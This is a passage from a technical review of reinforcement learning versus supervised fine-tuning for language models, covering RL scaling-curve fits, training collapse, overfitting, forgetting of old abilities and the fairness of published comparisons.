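If $A$ is greater than $R_0$ and $B$ is positive, the sigmoid rises at every value of $C$. Fitting it to a run assumes that the run improves monotonically, so a good fit can't be evidence that RL generally improves monotonically. The fits also leave out about the first 1,500 hours, when progress follows a different pattern and less stable recipes can stall.

The curve does not predict collapse either. A run with the parameters in the first table would have made 65 per cent of its gain by 3,500 hours, and the formula would predict a large further improvement. But the baseline became unstable at about that point. Khatri and colleagues write that many algorithms level off early or get worse with more compute. They found that a stable recipe improves predictably, but the developer first has to find out whether the recipe is stable.

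*IsoCompute Playbook*, discussed below, uses a method that hides declines more directly. It fits a rising curve to only the measurements at which a run beats its previous best. Like keeping the best checkpoint, this shows the best model a given compute budget can produce, but the fitted curves can't show how often training makes a model worse.

### Other formulas and other tasks

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics with GRPO. They ran each configuration three times. For a model with $N$ parameters, they found that the error rate $L$ on held-out problems followed

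$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $E(N)$, $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are fitted. If $k$ is 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so an error rate of 50 per cent falls to about 40. Larger models have a larger $k$, but it levels off towards $K_{\max}$. The formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, it predicted the learning curve of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same kind of formula worked for Llama 3 models.

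This power law implies that the error rate approaches zero as compute grows, which is why it gave a ceiling of 1.0 in the ScaleRL study. The two results are compatible if these runs ended before the curve flattened. The largest run used about $10^{20}$ operations, which one H100 graphics card could do in a little over a day at its theoretical top speed. The formula probably describes the middle of an RL run well but predicts its final performance poorly.

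In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also forecast performance on subjects outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, either on mathematics alone or on mathematics with some programming, fitted curves to the first 200 updates, and continued training to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance.

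Both formulas fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. This is unsurprising because, as the table for ScaleRL shows, a sigmoid also adds the same amount with each doubling of compute between half and twice the midpoint. The formulas separate only beyond that range. At four times the midpoint, the simpler one would give 108 per cent of the total gain, while the sigmoid gives 93 per cent. In the longer runs, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the other flattened like the sigmoid. A developer couldn't have known from the first 200 updates which formula a run would follow more closely.

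The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. Scores on single benchmarks fluctuated more than their average. Cheng, Huang and colleagues use a simplified model of how RL shifts a language model between reasoning strategies to prove that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute. Their proof supports forecasts a short way beyond the data, but not far beyond it.

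Developers publish little about their long runs. According to the same researchers, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This is evidence that a leading developer can keep a long run improving. But training scores are the easiest to improve, and one published curve doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

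Outside language models, predictability can depend on how performance is scored. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games. They could forecast performance at up to 100 times the compute when they ranked the agents against each other with Elo ratings, as in chess, but their forecasts of the average game score were much worse. In one game, the best model size for a given compute budget didn't always grow with the budget. The researchers doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

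### How to divide the compute

Developers also have to decide what to spend compute on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on H200 graphics cards to study this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the number of sampled answers, which is

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

for $B_p$ problems per update, $n$ answers per problem and $M$ updates. With a budget of about a million answers and 32 problems per update, 8 answers per problem allow 4,096 updates, while 512 answers per problem allow only 64.

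Any measurement first required settings that kept training stable, and these depended on how hard the problems were. On problems that the untrained model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty prevented an early loss of entropy and gave the best results. On problems it solved at most about 6 per cent of the time, these two terms made training unstable, and results were better without them. A recipe that is reliable on one set of problems may therefore fail on another, even with the same model. The learning rate also had to grow with the square root of the batch size. Increasing it in direct proportion caused instability, and leaving it constant slowed training.

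Once training was stable, the best number of answers per problem grew with the compute budget and then levelled off, at 512 on the easier problems and at a lower number on the harder ones. Khatri and colleagues found that over a much narrower range, from 8 to 32, the number made little difference when they kept the total batch size the same.

One reason to sample more answers per problem is that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. Even on the easier set, where the model initially solved every problem at least 30 per cent of the time, its success rate on some problems was near zero by the end of training, although the average reward rose. Sampling more answers per problem with the same total compute made progress more even across problems. Training only on very hard problems also made the model forget how to solve easier ones, but using easier problems for half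 of the training set largely prevented this.

### Overfitting to a small set of problems

RL produces new answers throughout training, but it can still overfit a small set of problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems. With 6,000, performance on held-out problems kept improving up to 512 answers per problem. With 500, it peaked and then fell during long training, and 512 answers per problem did worse than 256. The same kind of overfitting occurs in SFT with too many epochs, and it doesn't require a faulty reward or optimiser.

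In RL, a model can train on the same problems many times before it overfits. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same and varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model saw each problem. Repeating every problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 repetitions caused clear overfitting. The safe number of repetitions depends on how many different problems there are and how long training lasts.

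Held-out problems from the same source can detect this kind of decline, but not every decline. In the same study, training on mathematics made the larger models worse at logic puzzles while their results on new mathematics problems kept improving.

### A collapse after a long plateau

A run can also stop improving, remain stable for hundreds of updates, and then collapse. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights stayed fixed. The smaller model's reward depended on the larger model's success at solving very hard mathematics problems with the hints. After 200 updates, the hints had raised the larger model's pass@128 from 19 to 39 per cent.

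Further training brought no lasting improvement. Pass@128 stayed between about 38 and 40 per cent for several hundred updates, then fell to about 28 per cent near update 750 and only partly recovered. Around update 720, about 60 per cent of the small model's outputs were being cut off at the length limit, and its entropy and KL divergence from the original model were rising. Anyone monitoring only for falling entropy, the usual sign of a narrowing model, would have missed this failure, but the truncation rate was far above the 10 to 15 per cent at which the methods compared with ScaleRL had failed.

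In this run, the reward was the larger model's success rate with the best hint. A second run, which rewarded the small model if any attempt with any hint succeeded, remained stable. But it ended at update 750, just when the first was collapsing, so it doesn't show that the second reward is safer. With one run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

A sigmoid fitted to the first 700 updates would have predicted a permanent plateau near 39 per cent. Labiad and colleagues used the checkpoint from update 200 for their main results, which achieved nearly all the benefit with less than a third of the compute.

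### Does RL scale poorly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a different criticism, that RL improves models too slowly for its cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that RL helps mostly by enabling models to make good use of longer chains of thought. Models also get somewhat better at a fixed answer length, but Ord estimates that this gain is too small to drive much progress.

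Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord calculates that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer. If performance rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in either kind of compute, RL needs two tenfold increases to match one in answering compute. Early increases in RL compute were affordable because developers had started with very little, but Ord expected further ones to become impractical soon. However, developers pay for training only once, while longer answers cost money every time someone uses the model.

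This argument implies that RL improves models slowly, not that it makes them worse. A model that needs 10,000 times more training for a modest gain is still improving monotonically. A run can also improve quickly and then collapse, as the earlier 200-step programming run did.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's argument but objects that there is little data on how RL scales. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so long answers that are expensive now may become cheaper. Other critics reply that RL compute and inference compute aren't interchangeable. A model with little RL training may gain nothing from thinking 100 times longer, because it hasn't learned to use the extra time, and RL raises the level at which more thinking stops helping. Ord accepts that RL makes longer thinking useful, so much of this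 disagreement is about who pays for the compute and when.

Longer answers may also explain part of the slow growth. If each answer gets longer in proportion to the number of updates so far, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates. RL could then learn as much from each update as before and still look half as efficient when performance is plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Developers could improve the measured efficiency by limiting answer length, but they might lose some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

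The ScaleRL results partly support Ord's view that better results come with longer answers and much more compute. Raising the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the performance ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but the compute needed to make half the total gain rose more than fourfold, from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. However, Scout, a larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. The diminishing returns in a single run apply to one model and one set of problems, and developers can change both.

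## The two methods compared in the same experiments

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of one method at a time, with different models, tasks and measures, but several groups have trained the same model both ways. In these experiments, SFT sometimes has the smoother training curve, but it is more likely to damage abilities the model already had.

### Images and sudden drops

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on two tasks. These were naming the object in a photograph and locating an object from a description. Each task had about 10,000 training examples. They then tested the models on similar examples and on unfamiliar ones, such as artistic images.

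With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy fell sharply between steps 300 and 400 of 600 on artistic images, and between steps 100 and 200 on Ref-L4, an unfamiliar location test. The SFT curves stayed level, but Lu and colleagues had filtered the SFT data before training. They sampled eight answers to each problem and removed the hard problems, on which all eight were wrong. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

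| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artistic images | Ref-L4 | Average of four unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 59.1 |
| SFT on all the data | 93.7 | 49.6 | 72.2 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 71.6 | 59.5 |
| SFT without hard problems | 91.4 | 55.9 | 73.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last average, but the four scores average 61.1.)

GRPO ended above ordinary SFT on artistic images despite its sharp drop, and slightly below it on Ref-L4. The study therefore shows that SFT on selected data was steadier than GRPO, but it doesn't show this for SFT in general. Even that result is tentative, because the paper reports no repeat runs and one unlucky run could explain the drops. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for GRPO. The difference in training time is clearer, as GRPO took 3.2 to 4.9 times as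 long as selected SFT, even with data selection time included.

Lu and colleagues blame hard training examples for SFT's poor results on unfamiliar images. They argue that GRPO does not learn from these examples, while SFT makes its largest updates on them. To test this, they ran SFT for 100 steps on a set of hard problems and, separately, on an equal number of medium ones, which the model sometimes solved. Both sets raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 7 points. On artistic images, the hard problems lowered accuracy by 14.1 points and the medium ones raised it by 1.4. In another test, making hard problems 5 per cent of the training data lowered accuracy on artistic images by 3.7 points.

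### Recall of facts

The clearest result in favour of RL comes from Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models on 10,000 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and asked for short answers without reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training, so memorising the training facts could not raise a model's test score. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

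| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT on reference answers | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with an exact-match reward | 32.1 | 24.2 | 25.1 |

Ordinary SFT overfitted in all three model families. Accuracy on the training questions rose quickly, while test accuracy barely changed. With GRPO, test accuracy kept improving.

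The third row describes rejection fine-tuning. In each round, the current model answers every question five times, and the software randomly picks one correct answer per question for one pass of SFT. On Llama, test accuracy peaked and then collapsed. The training data change with the model, so this method is close to REINFORCE without a baseline, and the collapse is weak evidence against SFT on fixed data. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of negative examples, which is plausible, but their GRPO runs also had clipping and a KL penalty, which could have helped.

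Much of GRPO's lead came from its grader, a 72-billion-parameter model that accepted any answer with the same meaning as the reference. When the reward required an exact match instead, GRPO did slightly worse than SFT on OLMo and only a little better on the other two models. SFT was limited in the same way, since it learned from a single wording of each answer.

The gap was also much smaller on some other questions. On PopQA, SFT raised Qwen's accuracy from 17.0 to 22.1 per cent and GRPO raised it to 22.3. Neither method helped much on SimpleQA, whose answers the models had rarely learned.

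The hardest questions were the most useful for RL. The model had failed about 18 per cent of the training questions in all 128 attempts, and training on these alone achieved 83 per cent of the full gain, averaged over two datasets and three models. GRPO sampled each question 40 times over eight passes, so even an answer with a probability of 1 per cent had a one in three chance of appearing at least once.

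This is evidence against the idea that RL generalises better because it ignores hard problems. The image study's definition of "hard" was also loose. A problem that a model solves 5 per cent of the time fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time, so GRPO could still learn from many of the problems that Lu and colleagues removed.

### Keeping old abilities

A fine-tuned model can get better at its new task but worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points.

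In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained many models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

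Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language model experiments and 96 per cent in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the weight change explained at most 58 per cent.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that RL forgets less than SFT because it learns from the model's own samples. RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so the trained model tends to stay close to the starting model. SFT can train the model towards any answer in the data, however unlikely the model was to give it.

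An experiment on the chemistry questions tested whether the source of the answers affects forgetting more than learning from wrong answers does. GRPO and a simple version of REINFORCE sampled answers from the current model, while SFT and SimPO used fixed answers. Only GRPO and SimPO learned from wrong answers. The two methods that sampled from the current model forgot less than the two that used fixed answers. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than negative examples, at least for forgetting.

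### How close does RL stay?

*RL's Razor* also proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. The earlier example, in which answers A and B are correct and C is wrong, shows how far this result holds. The three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the table gives the KL divergence of several trained policies from that starting point.

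| Policy | A | B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest policy that is always right | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.22 |
| SFT with A and B equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| RL after about 570 steps | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| SFT on A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| SFT on B alone | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |

RL moves further than the theorem predicts, and if training continued, A's probability would approach 1. The proof assumes that each update moves the policy almost all the way to the nearest successful policy, and that the errors add up to a finite total. With ordinary gradient steps, the error in this example shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps, so the total grows without limit.

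RL still avoids the last row, and the difference can be much larger in real text. If a reference solution has a probability of one in a million under the original model, training on that solution alone moves the model towards a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The SFT solutions in Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics experiment came from DeepSeek-R1, whose different style may help explain why forgetting was worst in that experiment.

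SFT can also cause less forgetting than RL if the answers used for training are close enough to the original model's predictions. In the small classifier, any digit with the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the original predictions, and SFT on those labels kept more of the old ability than RL did.

### Changed rules

Models trained with RL can also apply what they learn to tasks with slightly different rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to say "left" or "right" in the test. The RL and SFT runs continued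 from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the changed rules.

| Task | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions, as in every SFT example, instead of following the rule in the prompt. That is a serious failure, but it probably doesn't mean that the model lost its ability to work out directions.

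RL also had help that SFT lacked from a checker, which responded to each attempt during training and let the model try again. In the card game, RL improved accuracy under the changed rules by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one round, for the same compute. But RL failed when it started from the original model, which did not follow the required format, and it could not restore performance under the changed rules after too much SFT.

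### An early peak

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked performance on the same card game during training. Llama's accuracy under the changed rules peaked at SFT step 140 and then declined, although loss on ordinary test problems kept falling. They then ran RL from many SFT checkpoints. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy only when it started between about steps 420 and 1,200, and it rarely beat the early peak. At those checkpoints the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the ordinary problems, which gave RL a good mix of successes and failures.

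*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, gives figures for two models under the changed rules.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint (%) | Last SFT checkpoint (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

On Llama, RL's final score is 6.4 points higher than SFT's, but SFT's best score is 2.1 points higher than RL's final score. Neither comparison is quite fair. The first penalises SFT for training too long. The second selects SFT's checkpoint, but not RL's, by its score on the changed-rule test, which a developer may not have. Chance also inflates the highest of several scores. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 234 problems, in which case Qwen's whole decline and recovery would amount to six problems.

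The same pattern appeared in a more realistic pipeline, in which Qwen2.5-7B went through SFT on reasoning traces and then RL on mathematics. Its average on six tests of other abilities fell from 55.3 per cent at the best SFT checkpoint to 51.1 at the last one, and RL raised it to 54.6. But accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 61.4 to 52.1 per cent during SFT, and RL raised it only to 52.3. The average recovered partly because RL raised scores on two knowledge tests above their earlier levels.

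### Is the learning rate to blame?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated SFT's forgetting by using poor settings. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by only 1.0 point and preserved 9.3 more points on old abilities, averaged over three seeds. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the general-knowledge test MMLU, well-chosen SFT settings matched GRPO's gain with almost no forgetting. The sweep in *RL's Razor* included no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 for language models, so it may have missed such settings.

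That was the paper's only direct comparison with RL. The main experiments compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, as in RL, but learns from a copy of itself that can see the reference answer. SFT and self-distillation were about equal on chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5, with settings that lowered scores on old abilities by no more than 3 points. Careful tuning removes much of the forgetting, but learning from the model's own samples can still help.

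In one experiment in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), the lowest learning rate tested avoided severe forgetting but also kept the model from learning its new task, labelling parts of speech. The paper suggests that other settings might let the model learn the task without severe forgetting.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, in which Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, separately with RL and SFT. SFT used solutions from Qwen3-32B and a learning rate 50 times higher than RL's. SFT made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen also forgot a lot, but after SFT it beat the RL-trained versions on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to the solutions, which suited Qwen better because they came from a model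 in the same family. RL caused forgetting too, and on many tasks the same RL data improved one model and made the other worse. Since both the data and the learning rate differed between the methods, this experiment can't show how much of SFT's forgetting comes from SFT itself.

Forgetting is hard to notice during SFT. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and how far the weights moved, but neither measure distinguished the runs that forgot badly from the rest. Developers therefore have to test old abilities directly, though they may not need many tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, testing three old abilities led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

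### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods similar compute and tuning, repeats the runs with several seeds, and chooses checkpoints by the same rule. The table shows how well the main studies meet these conditions.

| Study | Compute | Tuning | Repeat runs | Checkpoints compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GRPO took 3 to 5 times as long as selected SFT | One learning rate for both | None reported | Last |
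| Yang and colleagues | 400,000 sampled answers for GRPO | One GRPO setting; SFT settings not given | None reported | Not stated |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Not matched | 80 possible settings for SFT, 10 for RL | None reported for language models | Best trade-offs for both |
| Chu and colleagues | Equal | Ten extra SFT runs on one task | None reported | Last |
| Jin and colleagues | RL added to SFT | RL from many SFT checkpoints | Some | Best for SFT, last for RL |
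| Joshi and colleagues | Two epochs for SFT and self-distillation | 21 settings for SFT, 42 for self-distillation | Three seeds | Same rule for both, counting old abilities |

Equal compute isn't always the right standard for comparing the two methods, because RL has to generate its answers, while SFT starts with answers that a person or another model has already written. A developer who already has good answers can reasonably compare what each method achieves for the same additional cost, but a developer who has only a grader must include the cost of obtaining answers for SFT.

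The two methods should also have similar information, which is harder to arrange. In the factual-recall study, RL had a flexible grader, while SFT had only one wording of each answer. In other studies, SFT had more information. When Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems, SFT used solutions from a stronger model, GLM-4.5. SFT averaged 53.9 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 53.1 per cent for GRPO.

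Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to giving both methods the same information by running SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL. The SFT model matched RL's balance between learning new abilities and keeping old ones. This suggests that RL's advantage comes largely from the answers it finds, but developers would still need the RL run to produce them.
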